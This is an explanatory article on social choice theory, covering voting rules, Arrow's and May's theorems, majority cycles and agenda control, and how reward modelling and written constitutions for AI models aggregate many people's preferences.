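# Social Choice Theory and the Aggregation of Many People's Values

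## The basic terms, a worked example and a short history

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, interests or judgments into one decision. It began with elections and later expanded to economic policy, expert panels and, more recently, the training of AI systems shared by large numbers of people. Researchers describe decision procedures precisely enough to compare them, and prove which combinations of requirements a procedure can meet. The modern subject dates from a 1951 book by the American economist Kenneth Arrow, but people have worked on its central problem since at least the thirteenth century.

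### Preferences, profiles and rules

A group chooses among a set of *alternatives*, which may be candidates, laws or the possible replies of a chatbot. Each member has a *preference ordering*, a ranking of the alternatives that is complete and transitive. Complete means that it compares every pair of alternatives, and transitive means that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A *profile* is a list of each member's ordering, and an *aggregation rule* is any function that assigns a collective result to each profile. The result may be one winner or a ranking of all the alternatives.

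An aggregation rule can be literally any function from profiles to results. It amounts to a table with one row for every possible profile, and the entries need not be sensible. A dictatorship, which copies one fixed person's ordering whatever the others want, is an aggregation rule, and so is a rule under which the less popular of two options always wins. Three people voting on two options can produce eight profiles, and if the result may also be a tie, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to fill in the table. Theorists therefore often work with axioms. They write down properties that a good rule ought to have and work out which rules, if any, have them all.

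One such property is the *Pareto principle*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It requires that if everyone prefers x to y, the collective result ranks x above y. Hardly anyone objects to it, but Suzumura (2002) pointed out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook of the field, that it is very rarely enough to settle important questions, because almost every economic policy favours some people at the expense of others.

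Rankings are *ordinal* information. They show that a person prefers x to y, but not by how much. *Cardinal* information includes the strength of the preference, for instance as a score from 0 to 10. Most voting rules use only rankings.

### One hundred users and three answers

Suppose 100 people share an AI assistant and disagree about how it should respond to a contested question. It could give a verdict (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). Their preferences are as follows.

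| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A: verdict | B: both sides | C: decline |
| 35 | C: decline | B: both sides | A: verdict |
| 25 | B: both sides | C: decline | A: verdict |

The users are not unanimous about any pair of answers, so the Pareto principle is no help.

Under *plurality* rule, each person votes for one favourite, and the alternative with the most votes wins. Here A wins, with 40 votes to 35 for C and 25 for B.

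A *runoff* adds a second round between the two leaders, as in French presidential elections. Here B drops out, and the 25 users who liked B best prefer C to A, so C wins by 60 to 40.

The third approach is to compare the alternatives two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and beats C by 65 to 35. An alternative that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes is a *Condorcet winner*. Here that is B, which the runoff eliminates first. A loses to both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes it a *Condorcet loser* even though it is the plurality winner.

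The *Borda count* gives points for places. With n alternatives, a first place earns n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and so on down to zero for last. The totals are:

- A: 40 × 2 = 80
- B: 25 × 2 + 75 × 1 = 125
- C: 35 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 95

B wins again. Adding up each alternative's votes in the one-to-one contests gives the same totals. B, for example, gets 60 votes against A and 65 against C, for a total of 125. The Borda count therefore depends on how much an alternative wins or loses each contest by, whereas a Condorcet winner only has to win every contest, by any margin.

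The two ideas can favor different candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate beats each rival head-to-head, the closest by 11 votes to 10. But the loser of that close contest has a higher Borda score than the winner, 44 to 38, largely because all 21 voters prefer the loser to the weakest of the four candidates. Specialists still disagree about which of the two should win the election.

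So with the same user opinions, the assistant gives a verdict, declines or sets out both sides depending on the rule. The rankings also leave out how strongly users hold their preferences, which many people would consider relevant. Every tally above would be the same even if the 35 users who want the assistant to decline thought a verdict would be dangerous and the 40 who want a verdict barely cared.

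### Why two alternatives are easy

Take C off the menu and the disagreement between the rules vanishes. B beats A by 60 to 40 under all of them, because with two alternatives they all reduce to majority rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May gave a reason to think this the right rule for such cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents *May's theorem*, majority rule is the only aggregation rule for two alternatives that meets four conditions:

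- Universal domain: the rule yields a result for every possible profile of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters trade ballots among themselves, the result stays the same. Dictatorship fails this, and so does giving some people heavier votes.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. A two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo fails, since it favours one side.
- Positive responsiveness: if an alternative was winning or tied, and some voters move towards it while nobody moves away, it wins outright. A rule that declares a tie unless one side has two thirds fails.

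This proof covers the 100 users, assuming nobody abstains. Suppose they split 50–50. Reversing every vote produces another 50–50 split, so the result must stay the same by anonymity and flip by neutrality, which is possible only if it is a tie. Now suppose that 51 users favour A and A does not win. By neutrality and anonymity, B does not win when 51 users favour B, so A wins or ties with 49 votes. If two users then switch to A, positive responsiveness requires A to win with 51, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning covers any larger majority.

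The theorem is only as persuasive as its conditions, and people sometimes drop one on purpose. A criminal trial breaks neutrality by presuming innocence. Anonymity is questionable when some voters have much more at stake than others. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, in such cases, a majority rule that weights each person's vote in proportion to their stake maximizes total utility.

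May's result does not carry over to three alternatives. With two, naming a favourite reveals a voter's whole ranking, but with three it leaves out the order of the other two. Robert Goodin and Christian List proved in 2006 that if ballots may name only one alternative, plurality rule is the only rule that satisfies May-style conditions. In the example above, plurality rule elects the Condorcet loser. If ballots contain full rankings, "the majority's choice" has several reasonable meanings, which can conflict, as they do for the 100 users.

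### From Llull to Sen

The medieval Church faced this problem when its electors began to replace unanimity with majority rule. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, counts the Majorcan philosopher Llull (c. 1232–1316) among the founders of voting theory for trying to make majority rule workable with several candidates. Llull proposed a vote on every pair of candidates. Drton, Hägele and colleagues, in *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings*, report that in two of the three surviving texts the candidate who wins the most of these votes is elected. They add that the first text, written between 1274 and 1283, survives in only one fifteenth-century manuscript. Nicolaus Cusanus, a fifteenth-century cardinal, proposed something close to the Borda count. Neither he nor Llull gave a mathematical argument for his method.

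Jean-Charles de Borda presented his method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. He had noticed that plurality voting can elect a candidate who would lose head-to-head against each of the others. The Academy adopted the Borda count for choosing its members and kept it until 1800, when a new member, Napoleon Bonaparte, attacked it. Critics had already seen that voters could help a favourite by ranking its strongest rivals last. Borda replied that the scheme was "only intended for honest men", a quotation Suzumura takes from the economist Duncan Black.

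The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's colleague, preferred pairwise majority votes, and in 1785 he published a problem that still affects them. If a third of the voters rank x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. The majority preference is not transitive, even though every voter's ordering is. Each option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

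In the 1870s the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, found the same cycles and looked for a rule that would elect the Condorcet winner if there was one and still produce a result if there wasn't. His pamphlets hardly circulated outside Oxford. Black revived all this earlier work in the twentieth century and also found a condition under which cycles cannot arise. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be placed on one line so that each person likes them less the further they lie in either direction from that person's favourite point. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, exactly one alternative beats all the others. The 100 users' preferences fit this pattern on a line running from giving the verdict, through presenting both sides, to declining, because nobody ranks the middle option last.

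Economists had been following a separate tradition that began with the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a contemporary of Borda and Condorcet. Bentham judged policies by the total happiness they produced, which requires *interpersonal comparisons*, statements that one person gains more than another loses. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded much of the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) quotes a line from Robbins as typical of the period: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind." Economists who accepted this were left with little beyond the Pareto principle. Sen observes that they had essentially the same information as Borda and Condorcet, which was each person's ranking, with no comparison of gains between people.

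Arrow's 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, put voting and welfare economics into one framework. Arrow set out conditions and asked which rules could satisfy them, rather than examining rules one at a time. He proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets a short list of conditions that look mild. Many readers took this to mean that the whole project had failed. Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) argued that the problem arose largely because Arrow's framework allowed so little information, and studied what becomes possible when a rule can also use comparisons between people. Much of the field's later work, including its work on poverty and inequality, builds on this broader framework.

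### Training a model on many people's judgments

The same questions now arise in training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer shows people a prompt with two possible answers and asks which is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. The developer fits a *reward model*, a function r that gives each answer a score, so that differences in score predict people's choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

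A developer can also write down how the model should behave. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the original version of this method, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. A model revised its own answers to fit written principles, and a model's judgments of which answer fitted the principles better replaced some human comparisons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a later form of the document, in which explanations of the company's intended values have largely replaced a list of standalone rules. Anthropic wrote the text with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and its Claude models use it to generate training material, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. In October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the text around five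 values.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers who use either method are already doing social choice, mostly without saying how. RLHF rests on the assumption that there is one true reward function, which people's choices reflect with some random error. That seems reasonable for a question of arithmetic, but 40 of the 100 users prefer the verdict to a survey of both sides, and a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons treats their view as error around a common standard. The fitting still resolves the disagreement (under idealised conditions, by ranking answers in Borda order), but nobody chose that resolution for its merits. With a constitution, the problem arises earlier, because somebody has to decide who contributes to the text and how to reconcile their contributions.

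Conitzer and colleagues conclude from this that developers should decide openly whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the answers. In one of their proposals, the members of a jury rank the same set of responses, an explicit rule merges the rankings, and the reward model is trained on the merged ranking. Another proposal is to model individual evaluators, simulate the ratings of a representative population and aggregate those ratings. They expect a fairer system, better accuracy on factual matters and wider acceptance, but their position paper reports no experiment to test these predictions. Their diagnosis is better supported, because it follows from how reward fitting works when people really disagree.

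It is less clear how far the classical results apply to language models. An election has a short list of candidates and a ballot from every voter, whereas a language model has a practically unlimited range of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues stress that the developer must extrapolate from a few comparisons to new prompts, new answers and people nobody asked. They add that the trained model's behaviour is what ultimately matters, and that it can go wrong even if the reward model combines preferences well.

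People can also choose not to settle on a common answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. Different groups of users could likewise have different assistants. But a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and several systems built for rival groups might conflict.

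## Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

If everyone is to share one assistant, somebody needs a rule that turns many rankings of its possible replies into one. Arrow's theorem limits what that rule can be like. A *social welfare function* is an aggregation rule whose result is a ranking of all the alternatives, possibly with ties. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies all four of these conditions:

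- Unrestricted domain: the rule yields a ranking for every possible profile.
- Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always become the collective preferences, whatever the others want.

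The definition of a social welfare function includes a fifth condition, that the resulting ranking must be complete and transitive, which excludes majority cycles.

### Why anyone would want these conditions

Arrow required unrestricted domain because people usually choose a rule before they know what everyone wants. Three people ranking three alternatives, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 profiles, any of which might occur. The condition is too strong when people do know something about the preferences in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of dividing a pie among people who each care only about their own slice, where the rule doesn't need to cover anyone who prefers a smaller one.

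Arrow came to defend transitivity by arguing that the final choice should not depend on the order in which a group considers its options. He thought the Pareto principle debatable only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an awkward case for the principle, in which two men both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overestimates his own chances. Non-dictatorship is a very weak demand, since a rule that gave all the power to two people out of a million would satisfy it.

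The usual argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, illustrates this with an invented profile for the 2016 Republican primaries: 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Under plurality rule Trump wins, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich would win by 60% to 40%, a reversal that IIA forbids because no voter would have changed how they rank Kasich and Trump relative to each other.

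The Borda count also allows them. Suppose 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. B wins by 140 points to 120, but if C drops out, A beats B by 60 to 40. Strictly speaking, IIA concerns changes in people's rankings, not in the list of alternatives. The exact test therefore keeps C on the list and has the 40 move it to the bottom.

| 60 people | 40 people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 120 | 140 | 40 |
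| A, B, C | B, A, C | 160 | 140 | 0 |

In both rows, 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. The winner changes only because of where the 40 put C.

### A proof in four steps

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives an argument that needs no mathematics beyond keeping careful track of voters' rankings. The aim is to show that any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and IIA, and always produces a transitive ranking, has a dictator.

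1. Suppose everyone ranks some alternative x either first or last. Then the collective ranking must also put x first or last, even if people are evenly split. If it didn't, it would place some y at least as high as x, and x at least as high as some z. Now let everyone move z above y. By unrestricted domain, the rule must handle the new profile. Since x is at one end of everybody's ranking, nobody has to change their view of x against y or of x against z. So by IIA, y is still at least as high as x, and x at least as high as z. By transitivity, y is at least as high as z. But everyone now prefers z to y, so by the Pareto principle z must be above y, which is a contradiction.

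2. Start with a profile in which everyone ranks x last. By the Pareto principle, x is last collectively. Let people move x to the top of their rankings, one person at a time. When all of them have done so, x is first collectively, again by the Pareto principle. So there is a first person whose move takes x off the bottom, and by step 1 it goes straight to the top. Call this person Ruth.

3. Ruth decides between any two other alternatives, y and z. Suppose she prefers y to z, and give her the ranking y, x, z. Those who moved before her keep x first, those after her keep x last, and all of them rank y and z however they like. Everybody's view of x against y is now the same as just before Ruth's move, when x was last collectively, so by IIA y is above x. Everybody's view of x against z is the same as just after her move, when x was first, so by IIA x is above z. By transitivity, y is above z.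 The others' opinions of y and z made no difference, so by IIA the collective ranking puts y above z whenever Ruth does.

4. Repeat the argument with z in the role of x. This yields somebody who decides between x and y. It has to be Ruth, because in step 2 the collective ranking of x and y changed when she alone changed hers. The same goes for every other pair that includes x, so Ruth is a dictator.

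The proof relies heavily on IIA to carry results from one profile to another. It shows that any non-dictatorial rule breaks one of the other conditions under some profile, but not how often this happens.

### Restricting the domain

The best-known way to relax unrestricted domain is to assume that preferences are single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, such preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner and a transitive majority ranking of all the alternatives. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. Majority voting also satisfies the Pareto principle and IIA, so it meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, provided preferences can vary enough that nobody is always on the winning side.

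The 100 users' preferences are single-peaked when the options are ordered from giving a verdict (A) to setting out both sides (B) to declining (C). If the users are lined up in that order by their favourite option, the 50th and 51st both favour B. Majority voting ranks B first, C second and A third, which is transitive. Strictly, Black's theorem does not cover an even number of voters, because ties can cause trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's 1980 remedy, which adds a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. The narrowest margin among the 100 users is 20 votes, so a phantom would not change the majority ranking.

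This result is fragile, however. Suppose the 35 who want the assistant to decline prefer a plain verdict to a survey of both sides as their second choice. Their ranking becomes C, A, B, and nobody else's changes. Now A beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40, which is a cycle. The three alternatives can't be arranged on a line that fits these preferences, because the middle one would have to be nobody's last choice, and here each is last for somebody. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, notes that Condorcet's original cycle fits no line either.

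Anyone who relies on Black's theorem needs a reason to expect single-peaked preferences. Tax rates have an obvious order from low to high. But replies to a contested question differ in content, tone, length and caution, so users probably don't all judge them along a single dimension.

### Settling for less than a transitive ranking

A group could require transitivity only for strict preferences and not for ties. Then x may tie with y, and y with z, even though x beats z. Individual preferences sometimes follow this pattern too. Someone may not taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, and still prefer 9 to 7. Sen showed that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, but in 1969 Allan Gibbard proved that every rule that meets all these conditions is an *oligarchy*. In an oligarchy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,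 the collective prefers x to y whenever every member of a fixed group does, and any one member who prefers x to y can stop the collective from preferring y to x.

A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. An oligarchy that includes everybody is fair but rarely decides anything. The 100 users do not agree unanimously about any pair, so that rule would result in a three-way tie. A smaller oligarchy would decide more, but someone would have to pick its members.

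A still weaker requirement, *acyclicity*, rules out only cycles of strict preference. It guarantees that at least one alternative is unbeaten, and supermajority rules can satisfy it. In a possible cycle of k alternatives, each person can agree with at most k − 1 of the k steps, since agreeing with all of them would make that person's own ranking a cycle. So if every step needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the people, there is not enough agreement to complete the cycle.

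With three alternatives the threshold is two thirds. None of the majorities among the 100 users is that large, so all three replies tie again. With 100 alternatives the threshold is 99%, and more than 99% of 100 users means all of them, so each user has a veto. Kenjiro Nakamura proved a general result of this kind in the 1970s. If a rule decides every pair by the same list of winning coalitions and gives nobody a veto, some profile will produce a cycle once there are at least as many alternatives as people. A language model can give far more replies than it has users, so requiring only acyclicity helps little for such rules.

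### Weakening independence

Almost all familiar methods that use ranked ballots violate IIA, so many people regard it as the condition to drop. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected to the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, IIA would exclude voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from the comparison between Bush and Gore, although Nader was on the ballot.

Maskin accepts the case against spoilers but argues that IIA is stricter than necessary and discards evidence of how strongly people feel. The proposed replacement, *modified IIA*, requires the collective ranking of x and y to stay the same only if each person still ranks x and y the same way and still places the same number of alternatives between them. This weaker condition still rules out the spoiler effect in the primary. Nobody places Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either version, so the collective order of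 those two must stay the same. Plurality rule changes that order and therefore violates modified IIA.

In the 60/40 example, by contrast, the 40 start with C between B and A. An observer who knows only the rankings should expect a person's preference between two alternatives to be stronger when a third lies between them. Maskin proves this on the assumption that the observer has no prior reason to treat any alternative differently from the others. The 60 rank A directly above B, so their preference is probably weaker. The Borda count in effect weighs 40 preferences of two steps against 60 of one step, so B beats A by 80 to 60. When the 40 move C to the bottom, the evidence that their preference is stronger disappears, so on this view it is reasonable that A then wins.

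The main theorem is that the Borda count is the only social welfare function that satisfies modified IIA together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and a mild consistency condition. The consistency condition requires that if separate groups each arrive at the same ranking without ties, the alternative at the top of that ranking also comes top when the groups combine. Standard voting rules generally satisfy these other conditions, so modified IIA is what distinguishes Borda from them. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates with a new axiom that limits how sensitive the rule may be to small changes in preferences.

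An observer who knows nothing about the alternatives is a questionable guide once people can see what those alternatives are. If C is just a lightly reworded copy of B, the ranking B, C, A is no evidence of a strong preference for B over A. Yet adding C to the list still turns B's 60 to 40 defeat into a 140 to 120 win, and whoever writes the list can add such copies at will.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, proposed another way to weaken IIA, called *Coherent IIA*. Together with five other axioms, it singles out Split Cycle, a method that follows pairwise majorities and discards the narrowest ones in each cycle. In the 60/40 example there is no cycle and A beats both rivals, so Split Cycle chooses A, while Borda chooses B. Giving up IIA therefore does not settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

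### Choosing only a winner

A similar problem arises when a rule only has to choose one winner, as when an assistant gives one reply at a time. In Condorcet's example, three equal groups have the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If a rule chooses x and everyone then moves y to the bottom, two thirds now put z first. Any rule that follows the majority in such a case must switch from x to z, even though nobody has changed how they rank those two. The same argument works, with the letters changed, if the rule first chooses y or z. Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that choose a single winner, and even for rules that choose a set of acceptable alternatives.

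### The argument that RLHF cannot serve everyone

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied these results to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The argument from Arrow's theorem has three premises:

1. RLHF combines the preferences of many raters, each of whom has a complete and transitive ranking of possible exchanges with the model.
2. A democratic way of combining them would satisfy the Pareto principle, IIA, transitivity and non-dictatorship.
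3. With three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all of these.

Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically. Two developers with identical raters could end up with different models, so Mishra recommends that developers publish their rules. That recommendation is sensible even without Arrow's theorem, but the premise that democracy requires independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is doubtful. The paper describes democratic norms as treating all raters equally, which the Borda count does while also satisfying the Pareto principle and transitivity. Of Arrow's conditions, the Borda count fails only IIA, and Mishra gives no separate argument that democracy requires it.

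The paper's stronger claim, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", rests on a theorem that Sen published in 1970. Sen showed that no method of combining preferences can always satisfy unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and *minimal liberalism*, which lets at least two people each decide some private matter by their own preference. In Sen's example, Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, then himself, then nobody. Prude most wants nobody to read it, then himself, then Lewd. If each man's preference settles whether he reads the book himself, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle.

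Mishra replaces reading habits with users' private ethical standards, such as what counts as a harmful stereotype. The paper infers that a democratically trained model cannot respect the standards of more than one user, and recommends separate models for particular groups. That inference goes further than Sen's theorem, which shows that a conflict arises under some preference profiles, not all. The paper's own example contains no conflict. One rater ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The first rater decides between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3. The ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both decisions and the raters' only unanimous preference, for 3 over 1.

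Lewd and Prude clash because each cares about what the other reads. If users cared only about their own conversations, a model that adapted to each of them could respect everyone's standards without violating the Pareto principle. The problem arises when people care what the assistant tells others, as many do about politics.

RLHF avoids Arrow's theorem by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because reward fitting produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites from earlier work. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, because a model's outputs form a vast structured space and the model changes as data comes in. A larger space alone does not avoid the theorem, which holds for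 any number of alternatives above two. The space's structure could matter if it limited the preferences people can have.

Violating IIA has practical consequences for training. If raters split 60/40 as in the example above and compare all three replies equally often, the reward model will score B above A, but it will score A above B if the developer never samples C.

Developers can also collect more than rankings. If an odd number of people grade each reply on a shared scale from "terrible" to "excellent", ranking the replies by their median grade satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover grades. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people may differ widely in what they require for each grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility holds. Sen showed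 that numerical utilities likewise avoid the impossibility only if one person's can be compared with another's.

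## Majority cycles, agenda control and the idea of a collective will

Majority voting cannot meet all of Arrow's conditions when people's preferences produce a cycle. Suppose 99 users of a shared assistant fall into three equal groups, with the same options as before: giving a verdict (A), presenting both sides (B) or declining to answer (C).

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A | B | C |
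| 33 | B | C | A |
| 33 | C | A | B |

As in Condorcet's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, here by 66 to 33 each time. Whichever reply the assistant gives, two thirds of its users would have preferred one particular other reply. Plurality rule and the Borda count both produce a three-way tie.

### Whoever orders the votes can pick the winner

Committees often choose among several options by voting on two and then putting the winner against the next. With these 99 users, the result depends entirely on the order in which the options are voted on.

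| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins, by 66 to 33. A chair who knows the users' preferences can therefore make any of the three replies win by introducing it last, which political scientists call *agenda control*.

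The users could try to defend themselves by looking ahead. In the first row, the group that likes A best can foresee that A will lose to C, which it likes least. If it votes for B in the first vote, B wins and then beats C. But this only changes which order the chair needs. A chair who wants B, and expects the users to look ahead, can choose the first row.

Agenda control of this kind requires a cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner and people vote for the option they prefer in each round, the Condorcet winner wins whatever the order of the votes, provided the chair lets it onto the agenda.

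### Choices with several dimensions

Single-peaked preferences along one line rule out majority cycles, but many decisions involve more than one dimension. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when an option in a space with several dimensions can be unbeaten in majority votes against every alternative.

Five committee members are deciding how much to spend on parks and how much on roads. Each has an ideal pair of amounts, which can be plotted as a point on a graph, and likes proposals less the further they lie from it. Suppose one member's ideal point is in the centre and the other four form two pairs, with the members of each pair directly opposite each other across the centre. The central point then beats every rival in a majority vote, because a move in any direction displeases the central member and at least one member of each pair, who make up at least three of the five votes.

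If the ideal point of one of the outer four members shifts slightly sideways, that member and the one opposite no longer pull in exactly opposite directions, so some small move away from the centre pleases them both. It can also please one member of the other pair, in which case the centre loses by three votes to two. No other point is unbeaten either. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives the general test for an odd number of voters. A *median line* is any line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and an unbeaten point exists only if all the median lines cross at one spot. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to a continuous spread of voters, where the pulls in opposite directions must still balance exactly.

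McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when no point is unbeaten, some sequence of majority votes generally leads from almost any starting point to almost any other. The sequence can end at a point that everyone likes less than the starting point, and cycles generally do not stay near the middle. The proof assumes only that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally.

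Three people dividing $90 can show how. Each cares only about their own share, and a proposal may waste money.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $30 | $30 | |
| First | $45 | $45 | $0 | Ana, Ben |
| Second | $60 | $0 | $5 | Ana, Cleo |
| Third | $10 | $10 | $10 | Ben, Cleo |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, and at the end all three have a third of what they started with.

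The result shows which outcomes a chain of majority votes can reach, not how likely real groups are to reach them. As Feld and colleagues point out, the chair needs to know every voter's preferences, and voters have to support even the smallest improvement without thinking about the next vote. The chair must also be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however extreme.

Moving the outcome far from the centre may take many votes. Feld and colleagues calculate a minimum number using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The closer a group comes to Plott's symmetry, the smaller its yolk. If voters judge proposals by straight-line distance, and the starting point is at distance d from the centre of a yolk of radius r, then k votes can move the outcome to a distance of at most d + 2kr. With a radius of 1, it takes at least ten votes to get from the centre to a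 point 20 units away, and the proposals would have to swing back and forth across the map. Moving to any point nearer the centre than the starting point takes at most two votes. Feld and colleagues expect large groups to have small yolks, but they do not prove it.

### Stability from procedure

Many political scientists think procedures are the reason legislatures do not usually swing between extremes. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Kenneth Shepsle considered voting on one dimension at a time. Under this rule, the five committee members would settle the parks budget first and the roads budget second. Each vote is on a single amount, so the median position wins, and the resulting package is stable as long as nobody may propose changing both amounts at once. Real legislatures do something similar when they give different committees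 control over different subjects.

Another common rule is that the existing policy must enter the voting last. In the $90 example, the third proposal would then face the original $30 each and lose unanimously. A chair bound by this rule can only get outcomes that beat the existing policy directly. Announcing the whole agenda in advance also limits the chair, because voters can look ahead. Feld and colleagues report that in that case the chair can move the outcome outward by at most four times the radius of the yolk.

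These rules explain why outcomes are stable, but they do not show that a majority wants those outcomes. A majority may well prefer some other combination of parks and roads to the package of medians, but the procedure stops anyone from proposing it. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, add that the losers have an incentive to change the rules, introduce new options or take the decision to another body. William Riker, an American political scientist, argued at about the same time that institutions only postpone the problem, because people choose their institutions too and can disagree about those in the same way.

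### How often cycles occur

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) is the largest cross-country study of majority cycles, covering 253 elections in 59 countries and more than 420,000 respondents. Official election results rarely show how voters rank all the parties, so Barbaro and Kurella used surveys in which people rated each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings, put unrated options last, and checked which option in each pair a majority preferred. To see whether sampling error could hide or create cycles, they also drew 10,000 random resamples of each survey.

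None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and that cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the data to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They therefore report no robust case.

Actual ranked ballots lead to nearly the same conclusion. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) tested a new voting rule on several large collections of ranked ballots. *The Frequency of Cycles and Condorcet Inconsistency with IRV* (Song, 2021) used German opinion surveys about politicians.

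| Source | Data | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbaro and Kurella | National election surveys | 253 | 99.6% |
| Todd and Volić | US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.63% |
| Todd and Volić | Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Todd and Volić | Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Song | German surveys | 811 | 99.4% |
| Todd and Volić | Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.62% |

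The internet polls stand out, but most are tiny. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. With so few ballots, two options often tie, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling site. He found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300.

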